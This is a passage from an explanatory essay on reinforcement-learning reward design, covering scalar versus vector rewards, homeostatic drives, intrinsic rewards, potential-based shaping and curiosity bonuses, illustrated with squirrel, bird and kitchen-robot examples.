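A designer might try to teach this with a weighted sum, $w \times \text{food} + (1-w) \times \text{safety}$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Open ground then scores $10w$, the nest scores $10(1-w)$, and the tree scores 4 whatever the weight. Since $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ add up to 10, one of them is always at least 5, so the tree never has the highest score.

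| Day | Food | Safety | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.9 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Near the tree | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nest | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights would pick the tree if it yielded 6 of each. The problem arises when a compromise is worse than the average of the two extremes.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is a general limit. If some Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. The proof concerns the whole ranking because real learners rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also order the mediocre ones correctly. A designer who already knew the best routine could still reward the squirrel for each step of it, but that reward would be useless in a different wood.

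If the squirrel's reward is the lower of its two totals at the end of the day, the tree does score highest, with 4 against 0 for each of the other two options. This reward is still one number, so it isn't a counterexample to scalar reward as such. But it depends on the whole day. At dawn, one unit of food and one unit of safety are equally worthless on their own, because either leaves the lower total at 0. After the squirrel gets one unit of food, a unit of safety adds 1 and more food adds nothing. This dependence on what came earlier breaks the fifth condition but none of the others.

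Letting the squirrel track both totals, and rewarding it whenever the lower one rises, makes the reward Markov again. If the squirrel gathers its four units of food first, it gets no reward for them, then a reward of 1 for each of its four units of safety.

Skalse and Abate's version of the rule compares policies by the lower of their *average* scores, and this small change makes it much harder to write as a reward. A squirrel that tosses a coin each morning between the open ground and the nest averages 5 units of each, so this rule ranks it above the squirrel by the tree. The rule gives both the open ground and the nest a score of 0, yet it ranks a coin toss between them above either one. That breaks independence, so no single number can represent the rule, even one that depends on the whole day. This matters little for the squirrel, because being safe on one day doesn't help if a hawk kills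 it on another.

A single number also can't represent strict priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an agent for which one outcome is infinitely bad, so that no benefit justifies even a tiny extra chance of it. Suppose a kitchen robot's designer sets a penalty of a million for burning down the house. An extra risk of one in ten million then lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, and the reward for a single clean plate outweighs it. Any finite penalty can be outweighed in this way if the extra risk is small enough. Such preferences violate continuity, and the paper shows that representing them takes two numbers, with the second used only when the first is exactly tied.

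A designer might well want a machine to rank one need strictly above another, but the rule is severe. A squirrel that ranked safety strictly above food would never leave its nest if leaving carried any extra risk.

### The case for several rewards

Silver and colleagues defended the single number partly by pointing out that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations fail in cases like the squirrel's. They propose a *vector* reward, a list with one number for each objective. They consider this more general because a single reward is a list of length one.

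They also argue that a vector helps when priorities change. Suppose our squirrel has learned with a weight of 0.9 on food, so it values the three days at 9, 4 and 1. Hawks arrive, and the right weight falls to 0.1. A squirrel that stored only the combined values has to learn again from experience. One that stored food and safety separately can recalculate the values as 1, 4 and 9 and stay in the nest that morning. When something goes wrong, separate values also make it easier for a person to find out which trade-off the agent made.

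Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language. They doubt that it could produce the full range of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. This seems to me their weakest point, because an agent with a single reward also has a reason to protect trust if it will need the other person's help later. AlphaZero likewise learned to protect its king and keep its pieces mobile, though its only reward was for winning.

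Vamplew and colleagues also consider the reply that an agent could derive several internal rewards from one global scalar. Evolution did something like this, since selection for reproduction produced animals with taste sensors that reward them for a nutrient long before its benefits arrive. A program might likewise create its own reward signals for events that tend to precede its main reward, to get more frequent feedback. They answer that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure and would still need a way to decide between several values. They think it is more practical for designers to build in the separate rewards.

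That is a reasonable argument about engineering, but it doesn't show that a single number is insufficient in principle. An agent could still be evaluated by one external number while learning from several internal ones, as Silver and colleagues' footnote allows.

### Many needs in one signal

The needs inside an animal can also feed into one reward without fixed weights. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, a setpoint $h_i^*$. They define the animal's *drive* as its overall distance from these setpoints, and its reward as the reduction in drive:

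$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and an animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. Its drive is $\sqrt{81 + 1}$, about 9.06. One unit of food lowers the drive to $\sqrt{16 + 1}$, about 4.12, for a reward of 4.9. One unit of water instead lowers the drive only to 9, for a reward of 0.06. If the shortages were swapped, the rewards would be too.

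Vamplew and colleagues object that the exchange rate of any common currency in the brain changes with context, which they take as evidence against a single objective. Keramati and Gutkin show that a changing exchange rate is compatible with a single reward if that reward depends on the animal's internal state. They also prove that, with discounting, the policy that maximises this reward is the one that minimises the discounted total of deviations from the setpoints. Hunger works much like the squirrel's running count because it carries information about past meals into the present.

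Combining needs into one reward may still make learning harder. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) placed agents in a small grid world with four resources. Each resource topped up one internal level that slowly ran down. One agent learned from a single combined reward of Keramati and Gutkin's type. The other had four learners, one per need, and chose the action with the highest sum of their value estimates. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

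The combined agent needed a long initial period of random actions to do well, while the modular agent needed almost none to do at least as well as the best combined agents. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, four times its target and higher than the agents had ever experienced. The combined agent lost control of its other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

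The comparison is imperfect because the four separate rewards don't quite add up to the combined one, and it used a toy environment. A later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the idea to complex, changing environments. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the modular design also improved efficiency there.

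### How much of this concerns drives?

Most of the objection to scalar reward concerns how to write down a goal. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the effect of reward on learning, so their results can't show whether a bounded agent would do better with a curiosity bonus. Food and safety are also part of what it means for a squirrel to do well, while curiosity mostly helps it get them. A designer could accept the whole case for vector rewards and give a robot separate scores for cleanliness and safety without adding a built-in drive.

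Designers usually add a drive as another term in a weighted sum, so the kitchen robot earns the same 0.2 for a new cupboard whether the kitchen is spotless or the sink is overflowing. The squirrel's problem therefore applies as much to people who add drives as to people who refuse to. A bonus that shrank as the dirty dishes piled up, just as water is worth less to a starving animal, would avoid part of the problem.

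The experiment by Dulberg and colleagues is the most direct evidence on drives, since its two agents had the same needs and differed only in the form of their learning signal. It supports giving a learner several internal rewards, but gives less support for making curiosity one of them. The modular agent explored well without any novelty bonus. The researchers explain that when the agent goes somewhere to meet one need, the learners for its other needs get data from places they would not have chosen. If that holds outside a grid world, an animal with both hunger and thirst may need less curiosity than an animal with hunger alone.

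## Why might a limited agent do better with a reward other than its task?

An animal has to satisfy both hunger and thirst, so rewarding a learner for satisfying each can help. More surprisingly, a designer who cares about only one thing might get more of it by also rewarding the agent for something else. Satinder Singh, later a co-author of "Reward is enough", worked out why with Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg in several papers around 2010.

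A reward defines an agent's goal and is also the signal the agent learns from. A reward of 1 per clean plate defines a kitchen robot's goal well, but it is a poor learning signal on the robot's first morning, when the robot gets no reward whatever it tries. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, point out that most researchers use the same reward for both purposes and seldom ask whether they should.

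### Choosing a reward to suit the agent

Their framework puts into a formula the arrangement of selection outside and learning inside that Barto and his colleagues describe. Let $A$ be an agent that is complete except for its reward, so that its learning method, its memory and the length of its life are all fixed. Let $R_A$ be the set of rewards it could learn from, $P$ the range of environments it might live in, and $f$ the design objective, such as the number of worms a bird eats in its life. The optimal reward is

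$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \, [\, f(h) \,]$$

Here $h$ is the history of one life in which the agent learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$, and the two expectations average its score over lives and environments.

The best reward $r^*_A$ depends on the agent $A$. A robot with a better memory may need a different reward for the same job in the same kitchens.

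The set $R_A$ always includes the plain reward, which gives the agent $f$ as it accumulates, so by definition the optimal reward can't do worse than the plain one. The researchers had to run experiments to find out whether some other reward does much better, and what it looks like.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use the reward to specify what the robot should achieve, not how, which seems to rule out this approach. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, including Barto, still think this is good advice for a designer who is guessing at a reward, since agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal. But they found their own rewards through an extensive search, and some of those rewards did contain useful knowledge about how to reach the goal.

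### Water, boxes and worms

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put a Q-learning agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed between lives but not during one. The agent scored a point for each step it wasn't hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking scored nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

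The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a value to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that beat the best reward that did not depend on thirst penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some agents got so much reward for quenching their thirst that they spent too little time eating.

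A Q-learner could have learned that water leads to food, just as our robot's estimates for opening cupboards rose after it found the tablets. But that takes time, and the link between water and food holds in all these worlds. With the link built into the reward, the agent had to learn only where the food and water were.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. A closed box always held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it during the single step when the box was half open. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so the agent could not score during that time.

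The best reward penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a shut one (−0.05). As a result, agents spent the time before food appeared running between the boxes and opening them, which an observer would probably call play. When food arrived at step 10,000, they started eating at full speed almost at once. Agents with the best plain reward only began learning about boxes then, and mostly settled beside one box and waited for it to close.

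The plain reward in that comparison gave 0.5 for being fed and −0.01 for being hungry, and the small penalty encouraged exploration somewhat as a curiosity bonus would. The agent's estimates start near zero, so each hungry step lowers the estimate for whatever the agent has just tried, making untried actions look better by comparison. Plain rewards that gave 0 for hunger did far worse. People who think task reward is enough can fairly count this in their favor, since the penalty produced a good deal of exploration even though the reward didn't depend on the boxes.

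The largest effect came from an experiment in which a bird searches for worms in three dead-end corridors. When the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it until it arrives there. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it as far ahead as it likes, but the model treats whatever the bird currently observes as everything there is to know. It can't represent "I have already checked that corridor". The researchers let the reward combine eating with a bonus of

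$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus is close to 1 for something it hasn't done for ages and 0 for something it did one step ago. Averaged over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each, the results were:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
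| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for worms ate about one in its life, far fewer than a bird moving at random. After eating once at the end of a corridor, it keeps expecting food there and gets stuck. The best reward pushes the bird onwards so persistently that its bad model of where food is hardly matters, though the reward doesn't correct that model.

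These are tiny worlds, and the researchers built them to make the point. The searches also took a lot of computation, since testing 54,000 rewards over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each comes to more than a hundred billion steps. Each agent with a good reward therefore benefited from far more experience than its own. Evolution has done this kind of search for animals, but a designer would have to do it in simulation or guess a good reward.

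### Which limits can a reward offset?

Sorg and colleagues then varied how limited the agent was. They call an agent *bounded* if its designer can choose only from a restricted set of agents, for example because of limited computing power. They conjecture that a bounded agent will often do better with an internal reward separate from the designer's, and that an unbounded one gains nothing from it. The designer of an unbounded agent can choose any rule for turning past experience into actions, including the best one for the job, and an agent that perfectly maximises the designer's own reward will follow that rule.

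Their first experiment used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, it had to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. For each depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best mix of the reward for eating and the bonus for doing things the bird hadn't done recently. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so the choice of reward made no difference. At 8 or more, the eating reward alone did as well as any mix. In between, the bonus helped a lot, at some depths at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. The benefit therefore rises and then falls as an agent becomes more capable, so a little more computing power could make a drive more useful to a very limited agent.

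The second experiment used the hidden worm again and added an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked and plan accordingly. This agent ate 0.115 worms per step, against 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best bonus and almost none for the forgetful bird without it. The bonus therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the forgetful bird and the agent with the good memory, which searched more efficiently without any reward for searching.

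In a third world, the middle of the map was a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. An agent rewarded only for worms kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The researchers added a reward term for how wrong the agent's model had recently been in each place. The best reward penalised this error heavily, with a weight of −0.963, and gave a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. With this reward the agent learned to go around the room, whereas a drive towards surprising places would have drawn it in. Its score rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, very close to the best that any agent avoiding the room could do.

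In a fourth world, a giant fan blew the agent backwards, an effect its model also couldn't represent. The reward tuned for the dark room did almost as well there as one tuned for the fan (0.078 against 0.081), while the worm reward alone scored 0.034. This suggests that a drive can suit a type of limitation rather than just one map, though two small maps with the same agent are weak evidence.

In the last experiment, Sorg and colleagues used a standard test problem that they hadn't designed, in which a program swings a two-jointed arm until its tip is high enough. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution of the value function except the coarsest. From many starting points, improving the reward helped more than refining the value function further.

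### Food four steps away

A different reward can help an agent that can't plan far enough ahead, though it can also go wrong. Suppose food worth 1 lies four steps down a corridor, eating it ends the day, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A planner that looks two steps ahead adds up the discounted reward of each two-step plan and takes the first step of the best one. At the start, every such plan earns 0, so the planner wanders at random until it comes within two steps of the food. A planner that looks four steps ahead finds a plan worth $0.9^3 \times 1$, about 0.73, and walks straight to the food.

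With an added bonus of 0.1 for each step nearer to the food, the two-step planner at the start values walking forward twice at $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, and any plan that includes a step back at no more than 0.1. It therefore keeps walking forward until the food comes into view. The four-step planner walks straight to the food, as it did without the bonus.

The designer might reason that a bigger bonus would work even better and raise it to 0.3. The two-step planner is as happy as before. But consider the four-step planner when it stands next to the food. Eating now is worth $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$. It could also step back, step forward again and then eat:

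$$0 + 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.81 \times 1.3 = 1.32$$

Stepping back is slightly better, so the planner steps back. Each time it returns, it makes the same choice, so it paces beside the food forever. The bonus that helped the short-sighted planner stops this one, which didn't need it, from ever eating.

The bonus pays for a step forward and charges nothing for the step back. The cure is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent the difference between the new state's score, discounted, and the old one's:

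$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this adds up to, write out the bonuses along any path, discounting each as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contains $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so they cancel. The same happens between every bracket and the next, and after $T$ steps only two terms remain:

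$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ approaches 0, so the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$ as long as the potential is bounded. If the task has an end, the designer sets the potential to 0 there. The total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gets the same bonus, and the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it.

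In the corridor, let the potential be −0.3 times the distance to the food. The step from the start to the next square then gives a reward of $0.9 \times (-0.9) + 1.2 = 0.39$, and stepping back from the square beside the food gives −0.24. For the four-step planner, eating at once is still worth 1.3, but the detour is now worth only 1.11, so the planner eats immediately.

The potential still helps the two-step planner, because the planner stops looking ahead before the terms fully cancel. When $T$ is 2, the term $0.81 \times \Phi(s_2)$ remains, and it is larger for plans that end nearer the food. For a short-sighted planner, the potential serves as an estimate of how good the final state in its plan is, as a learned value function would. If that estimate were exactly right, a planner looking one step ahead would behave perfectly.

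Singh and colleagues don't think shaping can replace intrinsic reward. They cite a proof by Wiewiora that, for a Q-learner, shaping is equivalent to starting with different estimates, which experience eventually overwrites. The box agents would need a bonus that lasted through 10,000 steps without food. They also argue that preserving the best policy helps little if the agent can't reach it. For example, the forgetful bird plans without limit in a faulty model, so the shaping bonuses would cancel in its plans and it would stay stuck. It needs a reward that changes what it is trying to do. Shaping is enough for the corridor planner, whose only problem is that it stops looking ahead too soon.

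### Knowledge as part of the state

The formula doesn't cover a bonus for opening new cupboards, because that bonus depends on what the robot has seen as well as on the state of the kitchen. An unopened cupboard may look identical to one that the robot opened and shut yesterday. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the theory to such cases by counting the agent's knowledge as part of the state.

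Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward of 21, or take a penalty of 5 to crawl to a bush that has a one in ten chance of being the better source of food. Looking at the bush changes nothing in the garden, but it moves the caterpillar from a state of not knowing which plant is better to a state of knowing. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing. The *value of information* is how much more reward the agent can expect from there because of what it has learned. Watching television for hours might give an agent plenty of information without increasing the reward it can expect.

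The potential can then depend on the agent's whole history $h$, and the bonus has the same form as before:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

The sum telescopes for the same reason. So if a learning algorithm is the best one for a given range of worlds, counting all the reward it collects while learning, it remains the best after the designer adds such a bonus. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that any bonus not of this form will mislead the best learner in some world.

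Suppose we encourage curiosity by setting the potential to 0.2 times the number of cupboards our robot has opened. Opening the first one gives a bonus of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. If the robot opens no more, it gets $0.18 - 0.2 = -0.02$ on every later step. The discounted sum of these penalties is exactly −0.18, which cancels the bonus. A robot that plans far enough ahead therefore gains nothing from opening a cupboard except whatever is in it, while a robot that learns slowly or plans only a few steps ahead still gets encouragement when it needs it.

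In the first test, a learning program had to produce gamblers, each with ten pulls in total on two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without help, the program gradually learned to produce gamblers that wasted fewer pulls on trying both machines. It learned this sooner with a shaped bonus based on how many times a gambler pulled the first machine that paid out. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded that count directly, the program ended up producing gamblers that stuck with that machine even when it was the bad one.

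The second theorem covers the more usual case, in which an agent trains for a while and people judge its final policy. Here the potential must never fall and must have an upper limit. Its total rise is then limited, so its influence eventually becomes negligible and the best policy for the shaped reward is nearly the best for the task. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, using the number of different levers tried as the potential. An agent with this bonus tried more levers than one without it and still settled on the right lever. A different bonus, which rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, made the agent keep leaving the right lever to pull others.

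Their largest test was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and gets a reward of −1 for every step it takes. Rewarding the car for its distance from the valley floor taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Turning the same distance into an ordinary potential stopped this behaviour but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back. With a potential based on the furthest the car had ever been from the valley floor, which never falls, the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

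So a designer can often add curiosity without corrupting the goal, but the guarantee covers only the best behaviour. A particular learner may not reach that behaviour any faster, as the second version of the car shows, and someone still has to think of a good potential. A potential with a ceiling must also eventually stop giving reward, so it could never keep the forgetful bird searching for worms that never stop moving.

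### The queen

A chess program doesn't need an innate drive to protect its queen. Steve Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, used this example in an online discussion to argue against the claim that agents need an innate drive for curiosity. The queen is the strongest piece, and a program that keeps giving it away will lose, but the program can learn this from experience or work out the consequences in each position. AlphaZero had no such drive and plays very well.

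*How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on Chess.com, describes how researchers tracked the weight that AlphaZero's value function gave each piece during training. AlphaZero's valuation of material first moved closer to that of Stockfish 8, a strong conventional program, and later moved away. Beginners learn that a queen is worth nine pawns, and a fixed reward for keeping the queen would have kept pushing AlphaZero towards that rule after it had learned something better.

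The argument is convincing for queens, and it counts against many proposed drives. If losing something reliably leads to failure on the task, and the agent fails often enough to learn the connection, its value function will come to assign a low value to states that follow the loss. The thirst penalty in the 2009 experiment was a drive against this kind of loss, and a longer-lived agent could probably have done without it.

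Unlike assigning value to queens in chess, curiosity can affect whether an agent gets the evidence it needs to learn. A chess program plays its games to the end either way, so it gets evidence of whether queens help it win, but a robot with no reason to open doors may never get evidence that opening them helps with its task.

Byrnes largely agrees. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training, but that designers could plausibly switch it off once the system is intelligent enough to look for information because it is useful. People also look for information for this reason. He describes reading a mind-numbingly boring book, against his curiosity, because it would help him do something he wanted to do.

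*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a capable AI probably has to notice when something surprises it and keep investigating until it understands, as curiosity leads people to do. This doesn't mean the AI must enjoy investigating or value it for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a smart AI without curiosity wouldn't need to give itself the feeling, because it could investigate whatever looks useful without it.

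Two of the experiments above support this. The bird with a good memory searched the corridors only to find worms, and it searched better than the bird with the drive. The program that made gamblers used only their winnings, over a great many short lives, to learn roughly how much to try both machines. But both had advantages that a robot on its first morning lacks. The bird's designers gave it the right sort of memory for its problem, and the program could start again any number of times.

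### Does more computation make drives unnecessary?

If drives make up for an agent's limits, the drives that make up for some of those limits seem likely to stop being useful as computers get faster. The bird that could see the worm needed no help from a drive once it could plan 8 steps ahead. Real problems need far more than 8 steps, but a good value function reduces how far ahead a planner has to look.

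Faster planning doesn't overcome other limits. The forgetful bird could already plan as far ahead as it liked, but it ate only one worm in 10,000 steps because it couldn't remember where it had been. Without that memory, more computation would only have produced more careful plans based on the same mistake. A designer could use computing power for a richer memory instead, but would have to know what is worth remembering or let the agent discover it.

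Limited experience can also make a different reward better. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with a long enough life in an unchanging world, and a learning method that eventually gets everything right, would end up doing as well as possible with its task as the reward. But the design objective usually counts the agent's whole life, including the time before it becomes competent, so how fast it learns matters more than how well it ends up performing. They quote a similar conclusion by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. A creature that fully understood how the world works would do best by simply trying to have as many descendants as possible, but one without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex.

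A chess program can turn computation into experience because it has the exact rules and can play itself as often as the computer allows. A robot has no exact rules for simulating a kitchen. Faster computers let it learn more from each cupboard it opens and practise in an imperfect model, but it still needs experience from the real kitchen. I therefore expect some reason to explore to remain valuable for a long time for agents that have to learn in the real world, whether that reason comes from a built-in reward or from earlier training.

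"Unlimited" is also a much stronger condition than "very powerful". In Sorg and colleagues' scheme, an agent has no use for a separate reward only if its behaviour is already the best possible in its environment. If Sutton and Javed are right that the world is always vastly more complex than the agent, no real system will ever meet that condition. The limits that matter will change, though, and a reward that suited one agent may not suit its successor, as the pacing planner in the corridor shows.

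Some drives would interfere less than others as an agent's abilities improved. The penalty that kept the agent out of the dark room depends on how wrong its model is there, so if a better memory made the model accurate, the penalty would shrink to almost nothing and the agent could start using the room. A potential-based bonus similarly has less effect on an agent's behavior as the agent looks further ahead. The forgetful bird's bonus wouldn't shrink in this way. It weighed nearly seven times as much as eating, and a bird that kept it after its memory improved would still get most of its reward for going wherever it hadn't been lately, even when it knew exactly where the worm was.

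## How do built-in drives for curiosity, competence and control work?

Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right. A player who chooses at random opens it about once in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, tries. If the only reward is for opening the lock, an agent gets nothing for 19 correct choices or for one. Until it first succeeds, it has no sign of whether it is getting closer, like the kitchen robot before its first load of dishes.

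Random play succeeds nearly as rarely in some video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to avoid traps and collect keys that open doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

Now suppose the lock has a display that counts the correct choices so far and goes back to 0 after a mistake, and the designer adds a bonus for every number the agent hasn't seen before. The agent has a reason to repeat the choices that led to its highest number and then try something new. It learns the right choice from each mistake, so an agent with a good memory makes about ten mistakes on average and opens the lock on about its eleventh try.

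Without the display, the bonus would be useless, because the agent would see the same thing whether it had chosen well or badly. At best, it could avoid repeating sequences, and it would still need more than half a million tries on average to succeed. A drive can help only when the agent's observations contain signs of progress that its task reward leaves out.

### Curiosity

The simplest curiosity bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before. A common version gives $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit, which is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. This works for the lock, whose display has only 21 possible values. But a robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so nearly every image would count as new.

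Most other curiosity rewards use a model that predicts what will happen next. The oldest type rewards prediction error, also called surprise:

$$r^{i}_t = -\log_2 p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigned in advance to the state that followed. A state with a probability of 100% gives a reward of 0 bits, and one with a probability of 50% gives 1 bit.

Suppose our kitchen robot knows that the dishwasher tablets are in one of four cupboards, each equally likely. If it opens a cupboard and finds them, the surprise is 2 bits. If the tablets aren't there, which has a probability of 3/4, the surprise is 0.42 bits. Opening the cupboard therefore gives 0.81 bits of surprise on average. If the robot can also toss a fair coin, each toss gives 1 bit, so a robot that maximises surprise will keep tossing the coin instead of looking for the tablets.

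*Information gain* avoids this problem by rewarding changes in what the agent believes about the world:

$$r^{i}_t = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h_t, s_t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid h_t, s_t)}{p(\theta \mid h_t)}$$

Each $\theta$ is one way the world might be, such as "the tablets are in the third cupboard", and $h_t$ is everything the agent had experienced before it saw $s_t$. Finding the tablets reduces four possibilities to one, a gain of 2 bits, and finding an empty cupboard reduces four to three, a gain of 0.42 bits. The average is again 0.81 bits. The coin gives 0 bits, because the robot already knew it was fair and learns nothing about it from a toss.

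Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that this relationship holds in general. Expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world worked. The surprise is all information in the cupboard and all randomness in the coin toss. Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the ideal reward, but it is usually impossible to compute because the agent would have to keep a probability for every way the world might be and update all of them after every step.

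*Learning progress*, Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding better predictions, is a cheaper substitute. It compares the model's prediction of an event before and after the model learns from that event:

$$r^{i}_t = \log_2 p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}; \text{new model}) - \log_2 p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}; \text{old model})$$

If a robot's model gives a 50% chance that a tap will run when the robot turns the handle, and a 90% chance after the robot has tried it, the reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bits. The probability of a coin landing heads stays at 50% after the robot flips it, so the reward is 0.

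This works less well when the model is a neural network, because each update is rough. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that a single update can greatly reduce the error anywhere, even where the outcome is pure chance. An agent that measured progress from single updates therefore earned reward for noise and could do worse than one that wandered at random.

*Random network distillation*, the method of Burda and colleagues, gets rid of the question of what will happen next. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has had, and the bonus is its error:

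$$r^{i}_t = \lVert \hat f(s_t) - f(s_t) \rVert^2$$

The numbers have no meaning, but they are useful because the second network learns to reproduce them for familiar observations and stays bad at it for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the second network on many zeros and a few examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as they added examples. The coin stops being interesting too, because a picture of heads always produces the same numbers, and the second network soon learns the numbers for both faces.

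The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the bonus measures. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it isn't a visit count and that how fast it falls depends on the details of training. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the bonus eventually disappears as the second network learns to make good predictions for observations in general.

Some researchers would not call all of these methods curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds four features in the tradition: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model during the interaction, a reward based on how much the system improves, and actions chosen to obtain that reward. A robot that gets a bonus for unfamiliar cupboards does not qualify, because it needs no model of cupboards and gets no reward for understanding them.

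### Competence

Curiosity rewards an agent for finding something out, while a competence drive rewards it for getting better at making something happen. In 2004, Singh and colleagues tested one such drive in a simulated playroom. The room had a light switch, a ball, a bell, one block that turned music on, another that turned it off, and a toy monkey that cried out if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing.

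The designers decided that changes in light and sound would count as interesting. The first time the agent caused such a change, it started learning a skill for causing it again, along with a model of how well the skill worked. Its intrinsic reward for an interesting event $e$ was

$$r^{i}_t = \tau\,[\,1 - P(e \mid s_t)\,]$$

where $P$ is the probability that the skill's model gave to the event and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 1$, turning on the light gives 1 when the agent doesn't expect it and 0.1 once its model gives the event a 90% chance. The agent therefore keeps playing with the light switch until it can work it reliably, and then it gets bored and moves on. The intrinsic reward influences only what the agent decides to practise. Each skill learns from whether it achieved its own event.

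This gives the agent a way to deal with problems like the lock. Making the monkey cry out takes 14 basic actions in the right order, but an agent that can already work the light, the music and the bell needs only four skills in the right order.

The designers still had to choose the interesting events. In *skill discovery*, the agent finds skills without being given such a list. One well-known method, Diversity Is All You Need, gives the agent a random label $z$ at the start of each run and rewards

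$$I(S; Z) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

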